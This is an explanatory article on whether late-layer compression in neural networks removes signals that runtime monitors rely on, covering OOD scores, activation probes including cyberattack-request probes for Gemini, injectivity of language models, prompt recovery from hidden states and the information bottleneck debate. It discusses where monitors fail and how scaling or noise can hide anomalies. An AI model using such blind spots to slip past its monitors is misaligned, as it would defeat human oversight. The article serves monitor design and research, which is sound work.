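# Does compression in a neural network's late layers erase the signals that runtime monitors need?

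## What runtime monitors read and what "compression" can mean

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a vector from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result, called the layer's activation. An image classifier produces one activation per layer for each image, while a language model produces one per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a classifier, the last hidden layer, called the penultimate layer, feeds an output layer that computes one number, the logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

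A runtime monitor is a detector that runs alongside a deployed network and flags inputs or outputs that need attention. Many monitors use activations, which the network computes anyway, so their designers must choose which layer to use. Because training rewards only performance on the task, later layers often discard or compress detail that the task does not need but a monitor may.

### From activation to alarm

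A monitor reduces the activations to a single number, the score, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Its designers often choose the threshold using only normal data, for example so that 95% of normal inputs pass without an alarm.

Monitors differ a good deal in which parts of the network they read. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for small embedded devices that tracks eight numbers. Two are the mean and standard deviation of the input. Two come from the activations of the first convolutional layer (their mean and the share that are zero), and one is the largest activation in a later, fully connected layer. The other three come from the output: the top probability, its margin over the runner-up, and the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes.

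*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They read the activation of every token at a single layer in the middle of Google's Gemini model. The monitors are probes, small classifiers trained on these activations without changing the model itself. When a probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues. The only added computation is the probe's own.

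### Three monitoring targets

A monitor may check whether a single input is unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a car photograph given to an animal classifier. None of the classifier's labels is right, so the useful response is to reject the image.

Monitors can also target the model's uncertainty about its own answer, because an ordinary input can produce a bad answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a probe that detects names, dates and other specifics invented by a language model. The probe reads an intermediate layer and estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented entity. Each entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", the signal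 may appear only in the last digits.

The third target is a shift in a whole stream of data, which may be invisible in any one input. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. The classifier's measured performance barely changed during the first wave, but a statistical test that compared recent images and outputs with earlier ones detected the shift after a delay. Such tests need many images. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, 500 images were never enough for a significant result, and 4,000 were enough only once the share had risen by 40%.

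### Kinds of shift

New data can differ from training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes or topics that training did not include, such as bicycles if the training data had none. Under covariate shift, the classes are familiar but their appearance has changed, for example through blur, noise, darkness or a new camera. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these shifts as independent axes.

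Most benchmarks credit a detector only for catching semantic shift. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a classifier should be able to handle familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, so those images count as in-distribution, or normal. A blurry photo of a dog, for example, would count as normal because dogs are a familiar class. But an operator may want to be warned about a dirty lens, and a detector that does this well can score badly on the benchmark.

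Researchers also divide OOD data into near and far. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, near OOD means photographs of other objects, and far OOD means handwritten digits or surface textures. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near OOD differs from the training data only in meaning, while far OOD also looks obviously different. A detector may therefore succeed on far OOD because of style and texture. ImageNet's thousand classes leave no clear line between near and far, so Zhang and colleagues labeled its OOD test sets near or far by how difficult they were for detectors.

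OOD detection is closely related to OOD generalization, which is how well features learned on one dataset serve a task on another. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measure both on the same networks. To measure generalization, they train a probe to sort the new images into their own classes. A layer can be good at one and poor at the other, because detection needs activations that separate new images from old ones, while generalization needs activations that separate the new classes from one another.

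### The standard scores

Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ on input $x$, and $h(x)$ for the activation at the layer the monitor reads. The simplest score comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It is the maximum softmax probability, and a low value is a reason for alarm:

$$\text{MSP}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

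The value is a poor guide to confidence on its own. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Part of the trouble is that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the overall size of the logits drops out. The energy score keeps it, and here a high value is the alarming one:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

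*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a normal CIFAR-10 image with a photograph of a house number. The top probabilities for the two images are 1.0 and 0.99, too close for any sensible threshold to separate, but the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

Distance scores use the activation instead of the logits. For the Mahalanobis distance, the designer computes the mean activation $\mu_c$ of each class on the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest mean, discounting directions in which normal data vary a lot:

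$$d(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the assumption. They scale every activation to length one, $z(x)=h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and take the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, $z_{(k)}$, with $k$ set to 50 for CIFAR-10:

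$$r_k(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and squashes it into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$p(x)=\sigma(w^\top h(x)+b)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from labelled examples, so a probe requires samples of whatever it should catch, while the distance scores require only normal data. For a language model, Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe averages the weighted sum over all tokens in a prompt.

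*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that the original Mahalanobis detector of 2018 used both low-level and high-level features, and that the field has since moved to using only the penultimate layer. Most published results for distance scores therefore come from a single late layer.

### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

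Suppose twenty normal images receive anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD images receive 8.5, 18.5, 19.5, 22 and 30. Of the 100 pairs of one OOD and one normal image, the OOD image has the higher score in 8 + 18 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 85, so the AUROC is 0.85. A threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty normal images (95%). It also accepts two of the five OOD images, those at 8.5 and 18.5, so the detector misses 40% of the OOD images (its FPR95) despite a respectable AUROC.

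Papers differ in how they define FPR95. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positive class, so their figure is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, catching all five OOD images means flagging the twelve normal images from 9 upward, which is 60% of the normal images. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different, although a single score can sometimes detect both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability detected a CIFAR-10 classifier's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93 and photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where uncertainty and unfamiliarity differ. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and have more than one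 correct label. Classifiers are unsure about these images even though they are in-distribution, and uncertainty scores distinguished them from real OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the opposite case, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' activations largely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

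Poor detection results can also come from the scoring method. Müller and Hein compared two strong ImageNet models on the same OOD images, using the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The more accurate classifier did worse, with an FPR95 of 58.2% compared with 31.3% for the other. They traced the gap largely to activation vectors whose lengths varied far more than the method assumes. Scaling the vectors to length one improved detection across 44 models without changing the layer being read.

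### Four meanings of compression

The dog example looks like compression, since the network did not need to distinguish cats from dogs, and the difference is hard to find at the penultimate layer. But "compression" can mean several things that need not occur together. In a toy case that separates them, a network classifies photographs as cats or dogs, and a monitor must detect whether each was taken by day or by night. An early layer holds two numbers for each photograph, one for the animal (−10 for a cat, +10 for a dog) and one for the light (−1 for night, +1 for day).

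If the next layer multiplies the light number by zero, a cat by day and the same cat by night produce identical activations. This is information loss, and no monitor reading that layer can tell the two apart.

If the layer instead multiplies the light number by 0.01, the cats cluster more tightly, and so do the dogs. The monitor can multiply by 100 to recover the original light number, unless noise or rounding has obscured it. Harun and colleagues describe this tightening as a shrinking covariance within each class. Its extreme form is neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around that class's mean.

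Activations may also come to occupy fewer dimensions. A layer can cause this by multiplying a number by zero, but also by deleting a duplicate. If the early layer had stored the light number twice, the next layer could drop one copy without losing any information.

Finally, a layer can keep the information in a form that a simple probe cannot use. Suppose the layer flips the sign of the light number for cats but not for dogs. Now +1 means day for a dog and night for a cat. Every linear probe for daylight has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while a probe that multiplies the two numbers is always right.

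A property can even become easier to read from a network's layers as the information about it decreases. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes and fitted one at each of sixteen points in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error in naming the class fell from 94% at the first point to 31% at the last, although no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. Training does not push the network to make a property easier to read in this way if the task ignores that property.

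To find the limit of what any detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the penultimate activations of both normal and OOD images. It still made errors, even on a very large model trained on internet-scale data, and they call these errors irreducible. But the errors only measure how readable the signal is to a linear classifier, and a non-linear one might do better. They also found that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful dimensions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, so much of the signal that the full distance missed was present in the layer. Without training the same linear classifier on an earlier layer, they cannot show that depth caused the errors.

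The output layer clearly loses information that a monitor could use. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two chest X-ray classifiers that compute five logits of interest from 1,024 penultimate activations, so the activations can change in 1,019 independent directions without affecting those logits. In six trials that changed the activations along such directions, a stream monitor on the penultimate layer caught all six changes, while a stream monitor on the logits missed all six. These trials altered activations inside the network, so they do not establish that real images vary in this way. But ordinary alterations such as blur and low contrast gave a similar ranking, with alarm rates of 97% on the penultimate layer and 52% on the logits.

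The more sensitive layer was the better guide to harm on some measures but not on others. Badea and colleagues used the monitors' signals to predict how much the classifiers' probabilities would worsen, and the average movement of the output probabilities predicted this best. Neither penultimate signal beat a baseline that always predicted the average harm. But one penultimate signal best predicted two other kinds of harm: a loss in the classifiers' ability to rank diseased images above healthy ones, and worse yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold.

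Pruning or rounding a model's weights to save memory is also called compression, but it is a different matter.

The claim that late layers erase what monitors need is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the target (an anomalous input, an uncertain answer or a shifting stream), the reader (a distance score, a linear probe or something more powerful) and which of the four senses of compression is meant. The question for the evidence is which combinations of these make it true that a late layer holds less than an earlier one.

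## What theory says a later layer can lose

An ideal detector, with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of how normal and anomalous inputs behave, can never do better on a later layer than on an earlier layer that determines the later one. Practical monitors are far weaker, and they can do either worse or better on a later layer.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. The entropy $H(Y)$ of a quantity $Y$ is the average number of bits it takes to record its value, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average number it still takes for someone who already knows $X$. The difference is the mutual information:

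$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

Call the input $X$, the activation at an early layer $E$ and the activation at a late layer $L$. Let $A$ be whatever the monitor must detect, for example 1 for an anomalous input and 0 for a normal one. The network computes $E$ from $X$, and then $L$ from $E$ alone. The data processing inequality is the fact that such processing cannot add information about $A$:

$$I(A;L)\le I(A;E)\le I(A;X)$$

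For detection scores, the argument can be made without information theory. The late layer is $L=g(E)$, where $g$ stands for all the layers in between. If $s$ is the best possible detector for the late layer, a detector on the early layer can compute $g(E)$ and then apply $s$. It gives every input the same score as the late detector, $s(g(E))$, so it has the same AUROC and FPR95. The best detector for the early layer is therefore at least as good as the best one for the late layer. The two are equally good if the detail lost between the layers has no bearing on $A$.

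*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in terms of stitching, which means fitting a map that turns one layer's activations into another's. A map from an early layer to a later one always exists, because the layers between them compute it, but a map in the other direction probably fails if those layers discard information.

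The inequality requires that $E$ determines $L$, but a single early activation often does not determine a later one. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer and add them back later, so $L$ may depend on something that $E$ lacks. In a language model, attention lets each token's activation depend on the tokens before it. The last token's vector holds only that token and its position when it enters the first layer, but by a late layer its activation may reflect the whole prompt. A probe that reads only the last token can therefore do better at a late layer without contradicting the inequality, which concerns the early activations of all the tokens together.

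The early detector in the argument is also impractical because, unlike a linear probe, it contains a copy of every layer in between.

### Why language models keep prompts distinct

The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't show how much a given layer loses. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a sharper result for language models in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that different prompts almost always produce different activations. A function that maps different inputs to different outputs is called injective. The result is surprising because several components of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can individually map different inputs to the same output. Layer normalization, for instance, removes a vector's overall size.

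The proof covers transformers that predict each token from the ones before it, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Take two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$. Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $r(s;\theta)$ for the last token's activation at the final layer, and consider the squared distance

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The network's components are real-analytic, meaning that each can be written exactly as a power series near any point, so $h$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by hand-constructing one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. For prompts that differ before the last position, they set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to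 the first token that differs.

A random starting point therefore gives these two prompts the same activation with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to the maximum length, so the parameter settings that cause a collision in at least one pair also have zero total volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot flatten it onto a set with zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of training steps.

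The theorem relies on inputs being discrete. Continuous inputs would give infinitely many pairs, and infinitely many sets without volume can together fill a space. The theorem also relies on the smoothness assumption. All 18 language models surveyed by Nikolaou and colleagues use activation functions that satisfy it, but the ReLU function, common in image classifiers, does not. ReLU outputs zero for every negative number, so two images that drive a unit to −1 and −2 produce the same output there. The theorem therefore does not apply to most of the classifiers in the OOD literature, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave even vision transformers as an open problem.

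If a language model's final activation uniquely determines the prompt, then by the data processing inequality, so does the full set of activations at each earlier layer.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six trained models. They compared about five billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none.

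A smaller test is more relevant to monitoring. The researchers took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and followed each with the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage contains, so predicting it requires no information from the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two last-token activations still rose from 0.046 at the first layer to 0.733 in the middle and 6.227 at the last.

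They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. The first token's activation depends only on that token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the activation. It then keeps that token and finds each later token in order the same way. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of the small model GPT-2, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

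### What distinctness leaves open

Two activations are distinct even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place. Activations also get longer with depth, so the growing distances in the fox test don't show that late layers keep prompts well separated relative to that length. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) divided the distances between the hardest-to-separate prompts by the average length of the activations at each layer. The result stayed roughly constant from layer to layer in models of the Llama and Qwen families, so by this measure late layers neither spread prompts apart nor squeeze them together.

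How much disturbance a layer can tolerate depends on $m$, the smallest distance between any two activations. If a disturbance moves every activation by less than $m/2$, all of them remain distinct. A larger one can move the closest pair to their midpoint and merge them. This gives a condition for rounding. If the layer has $d$ entries and the rounding grid has step $\delta$, each entry moves by at most $\delta/2$ and the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Rounding is therefore safe whenever

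$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per activation, so the step must be smaller than $m/64$. When von Strauss rounded this model's stored activations to 8 bits per entry, no prompts collided. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding method may have caused some of these collisions. It set one grid per layer based on the layer's largest entry, so a few extreme values could coarsen the grid for all the others.

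Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, but it does not force that network's activations onto a coarse grid. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of several models to 4 bits and still found no collisions.

The proof also treats parameters as numbers with infinitely many digits, which real training does not use. According to von Strauss, the theorem does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both of which are common. The collision tests partly address this gap because they used real models, but they covered only the prompts that the researchers tried.

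The larger gap is in what the reader needs to recover the input. SIPIT knows the model's weights, runs the model again for every candidate and uses the activation of every token. Even with these advantages, recovery depends on how much searching is done. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a different search on GPT-2's last layer. The search recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with a moderate amount of computation, and 97.5% with more steps and more candidates. SIPIT recovered all of the prompts in a test on 100 of the same length.

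Many monitors read only one token's activation, which makes recovering the text much harder. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct text from the last token's activation at the final layer. For three pretrained language models, it recovered 35–40% of the tokens in 16-token passages but only 5–6% in 512-token passages. The vector's limited capacity cannot fully explain this, since a transformer that Badger trained to reproduce its input reached 95% on 256-token passages. The failure also doesn't show that different prompts had merged into the same activation, because the decoder did almost as badly on an untrained transformer, and the injectivity theorem covers untrained networks too. Reconstructing a text is much harder than deciding whether to raise an alarm.

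In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) added noise to activations from the middle of Mistral-7B and tested how well two readers could identify which of 500 prompts each activation came from. A reader that chose the candidate at the smallest ordinary distance was right 7% of the time. A reader that knew the covariance of the noise, and used a Mahalanobis distance to discount the noisy directions, was right 100% of the time. If a monitor had used only the first method, the layer would have seemed to have lost nearly all the information that identifies the prompt.

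### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader part of the definition. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of readers that the designer allows, such as all linear probes. A reader $f$ looks at an activation $Z$ and assigns a probability $f[Z](A)$ to the true value of $A$. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best reader in the set:

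$$H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[Z](A)\big]$$

Write $H_{\mathcal V}(A)$ for the same quantity when the reader must guess without seeing the activation. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to A)=H_{\mathcal V}(A)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid Z)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible reader, this is the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can work out the plain text, so encryption removes no information about its contents. A reader that can only analyse ordinary language gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version, so decryption increases the information it can use.

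The photographs of cats and dogs by day and night give a numerical example of the same effect. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe has zero usable information about daylight once a layer has flipped the light number for cats. If the following layers then multiply the animal number by the light number, the product is +10 for every photograph taken by day and −10 for every one taken by night. A linear probe can read this product perfectly, so the usable information rises to one bit, while the total information stays at one bit throughout.

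This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the proof lets the early detector run the later layers before giving its score. A linear probe cannot do that here, since multiplying the two numbers would make it nonlinear. Usable information can fall with depth for the same reason, even when every input keeps a distinct representation. Almudévar and Ortega conclude more generally that representations can differ for a limited decoder but be equivalent for a more capable one.

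Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors and so is difficult to measure in trained networks. A probe's average log loss on new examples estimates the uncertainty that remains, so fitting the same kind of probe at every layer measures the usable information in each one. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become accurate with enough data if the set of allowed probes is simple.

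The definition still overstates what an anomaly detector can recover, because it is based on the best reader for $A$. A distance score is fitted without any anomalies and may perform much worse than that reader.

### When shrinking a detail hides an anomaly

Suppose a detail of the input has no bearing on its label, such as the brightness of the background. For normal inputs it follows $N(0,1)$, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For anomalies it follows $N(5,1)$. A layer multiplies the detail by $a$ and adds noise with standard deviation 0.01. The information that the layer keeps about a normal input's detail is

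$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{a^2}{0.01^2}\right)$$

The best detector simply treats higher values as more anomalous. With $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{5a}{\sqrt{2\,(a^2+0.01^2)}}\right)$$

| Scaling $a$ | Information kept (bits) | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.9998 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.994 | 2.9% |
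| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.64 | 87% |

Between the first and second rows, the layer loses more than 90% of the information about the detail, but the AUROC barely changes. This is because deciding whether an input is anomalous takes at most one bit, and the two groups start far apart. The FPR95 changes more, with the detector going from missing one anomaly in 2,500 to missing about one in 34. In the last row, the gap between the group means has shrunk to 0.005, half the standard deviation of the noise, and the detector misses most anomalies.

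Without the noise, the AUROC would be 0.9998 for every value of $a$ except zero, because a monitor could undo the shrinking by dividing by $a$. Noise lowers the AUROC when it enters after the shrinking, because a layer that shrinks a detail also shrinks any noise already in it.

A trained network normally adds no random noise when in use, but rounding has a similar effect. For a simple reader, other features can act as noise too. If background brightness shares a direction in the activation with a feature that varies a lot, a probe along that direction will mostly measure the other feature. A better reader may use a direction that avoids the interference, as Bell's second reader did.

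### When tightening the classes exposes one

Compression can also help a monitor. Suppose a layer represents two classes by a single number, with class means at +1 and −1, and an anomaly falls at 0. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, the anomaly is two standard deviations from either mean. About 2% of normal inputs are at least as far from their nearest mean, so a score based on that distance will sometimes fail to separate them from the anomaly. If compression reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, the anomaly is 20 standard deviations from either mean, and practically no normal input is that far away.

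Each class is now ten times tighter, and the layer may well hold less information about individual inputs. Detection is still much easier, because the layer discarded the variation that made normal inputs look anomalous. But this is true only if the anomaly stays at 0. If feature collapse pulls it toward +1 along with the normal inputs of that class, the advantage disappears. Measuring the spread of the normal classes cannot show whether this has happened.

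### What predicts a label and what marks an anomaly

Training gives the network a reason to keep whatever predicts the label. A representation $Z$ of the input $X$ is sufficient for a label $Y$ if

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=0$$

A representation $Z$ is sufficient if someone who knows $Z$ can learn nothing more about the label from the input. The input is a sufficient representation, so sufficiency alone does not require a network to discard anything. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so nothing more can be discarded without losing sufficiency.

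For a cat-or-dog classifier, the minimal representation is a single number, the probability that the photograph shows a cat. If a photograph of a fox gets a 1% probability, it has exactly the same representation as an ordinary dog with a 1% probability, and a monitor that reads only this representation cannot tell them apart. Fur color might have distinguished the fox, but a minimal representation does not contain it if it does not help tell cats from dogs.

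Minimality constrains only how the network represents inputs like those in the training data. The training objective does not determine where the network should place an input unlike that data, such as a bicycle. The network may place it between the classes, where a monitor can detect it, or overlapping one of them.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, turn this reasoning into a proof that some detectors must fail. They consider networks that learn from unlabeled images by solving a substitute task, such as recognizing that two altered copies come from the same photograph. Suppose the input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the substitute task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. Training minimizes

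$$\mathcal L=I(x_1x_2;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;y_1)$$

The first term penalizes information about the input, the second rewards information about the task, and $\beta$ sets the balance. If the representation is sufficient for the task and minimizes this loss, then $I(x_2;Z)=0$, meaning it contains no information about $x_2$. No detector that reads it can then recognize a new class that differs only in $x_2$. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness.

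In one example, the substitute task requires the network to tell faces apart, and the monitor must notice an unfamiliar expression. If expression is independent of all the information the task uses, the network drops it. Choosing training photographs by expression does not help, because selecting on one of two independent variables gives no information about the other. Even if they are only nearly independent, Fano's inequality still implies a high error rate.

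To test for the problem, Yang and colleagues split each dataset by class, training on 75% of the classes and treating the rest as OOD, so that new and familiar images differed in little besides their class. When they trained a network to match altered copies of photographs and used a nearest-neighbor distance as the score, the AUROC was 0.52 on facial expressions, 0.53 on car models and 0.61 on foods. A classifier trained with labels and scored by maximum softmax probability had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.79. These results fit the theory, but a distance score near chance does not prove that the information is absent.

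Failure is guaranteed only when the new class doesn't differ from the old ones in any feature the task uses. Yang and colleagues found that the same kind of unlabeled training worked well on far OOD images, and reasonably well on held-out CIFAR classes, which look quite different from one another. Training on captions can also help. A detector built on a model trained on captioned images reached 0.85 on foods and 0.81 on cars with its best scoring rule for each, probably because captions often name dishes and car models. It did no better than 0.59 on facial expressions.

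The theorem also assumes that training compresses away everything irrelevant to the task. Yang and colleagues take this to hold for deep networks in general. The injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues contradicts the strict form of this assumption for language models, because their activations still identify the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues present the result as a challenge to the view that networks learn by discarding information. The worked example suggests how a weaker version of the assumption could still hold. A layer may keep an irrelevant detail at such a small scale that rounding removes almost all of it, or that a simple reader can recover almost none of it.

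## The dispute over whether networks compress during training

Yang and colleagues' proof assumed that training compresses away everything irrelevant to the task. The best-known argument for that assumption is the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which Naftali Tishby and coworkers proposed between 2015 and 2017. Other researchers soon failed to find the predicted compression in common types of network, and much of the debate since then has been about how to measure mutual information at all.

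### The information bottleneck objective

Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to trade the size of a representation against its usefulness. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the representation, here the activation of a hidden layer. The best representation minimizes the objective that Yang and colleagues used in their proof of label blindness:

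$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I(T;Y)$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the label is worth. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the objective is never negative, so a representation that ignores the input is optimal. As $\beta$ grows, the optimum approaches the minimal sufficient representation described earlier.

Ordinary training doesn't include the first term, the penalty on information about the input. It rewards correct predictions and nothing else, so any compression would have to be a by-product. (Some researchers do add a compression penalty, and a later section covers their networks.)

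Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, argued that a network needs such compression to generalize, which here means to perform well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They relied on an earlier bound. When a designer estimates $I(T;Y)$ from $n$ training examples, the error can be of the order of

$$\frac{K\,|\mathcal Y|}{\sqrt n},\qquad K\approx 2^{I(X;T)}$$

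where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes and $K$ is roughly the number of different values the representation takes. Removing one bit about the input halves $K$, which improves the bound as much as collecting four times as many examples. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". But this is a worst-case bound. A representation with a large $K$ might generalize badly, and it might also generalize perfectly well.

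### The two-phase experiment

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) looked for compression in a network trained on a task with only 4,096 possible inputs, few enough to enumerate. Each input is a string of 12 binary digits, which stand for 12 points spread over a sphere. The label is also binary and depends on a property of the pattern that doesn't change under rotation. The network's layers narrow from 12 units to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Its hidden units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1.

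To estimate the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's activation with the number of its bin. They ran all 4,096 inputs through the network, counted how often each combination of bins occurred, and used the counts to calculate the layer's information about the input, $I(X;T)$, and about the label, $I(T;Y)$. $I(X;T)$ can't exceed 12 bits, since $2^{12}=4096$. They repeated this throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights, and plotted each layer as a moving point in what they called the information plane, which has these two quantities as its axes.

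The points moved in two phases. For the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over thousands more epochs, they lost information about the input, fastest in the layers nearest the output. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this second phase was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

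Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, the batches mostly agree on how the weights should change. After about 350 epochs in this network, the differences between batches outweighed their similarities, and the weights began to wander at random among settings that fit the training data about equally well. They proposed that this wandering removes details of the input that the task doesn't need.

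One of their results fits poorly with the idea that compression protects against overfitting. When they trained on 5% of the patterns instead of 85%, the compression phase also removed a lot of information about the label.

### Saturation and the ReLU counterexample

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and used 100 bins to cover the range up to the largest activation seen in training. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. A larger network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU with a different estimator. In the ReLU network, only the output layer compressed, and its units saturate at both ends as tanh does.

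A model with a single hidden unit shows where the compression came from. The input $x$ follows a standard bell curve, the unit computes $\tanh(wx)$, and the analyst sorts the result into 30 bins. Since $x$ determines the bin, the information is just the entropy of the bin number. Working it out for four weights gives:

| Weight $w$ | Binned information (bits) | Inputs whose activation rounds to exactly ±1 in 32-bit arithmetic |
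|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 4.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 93% |

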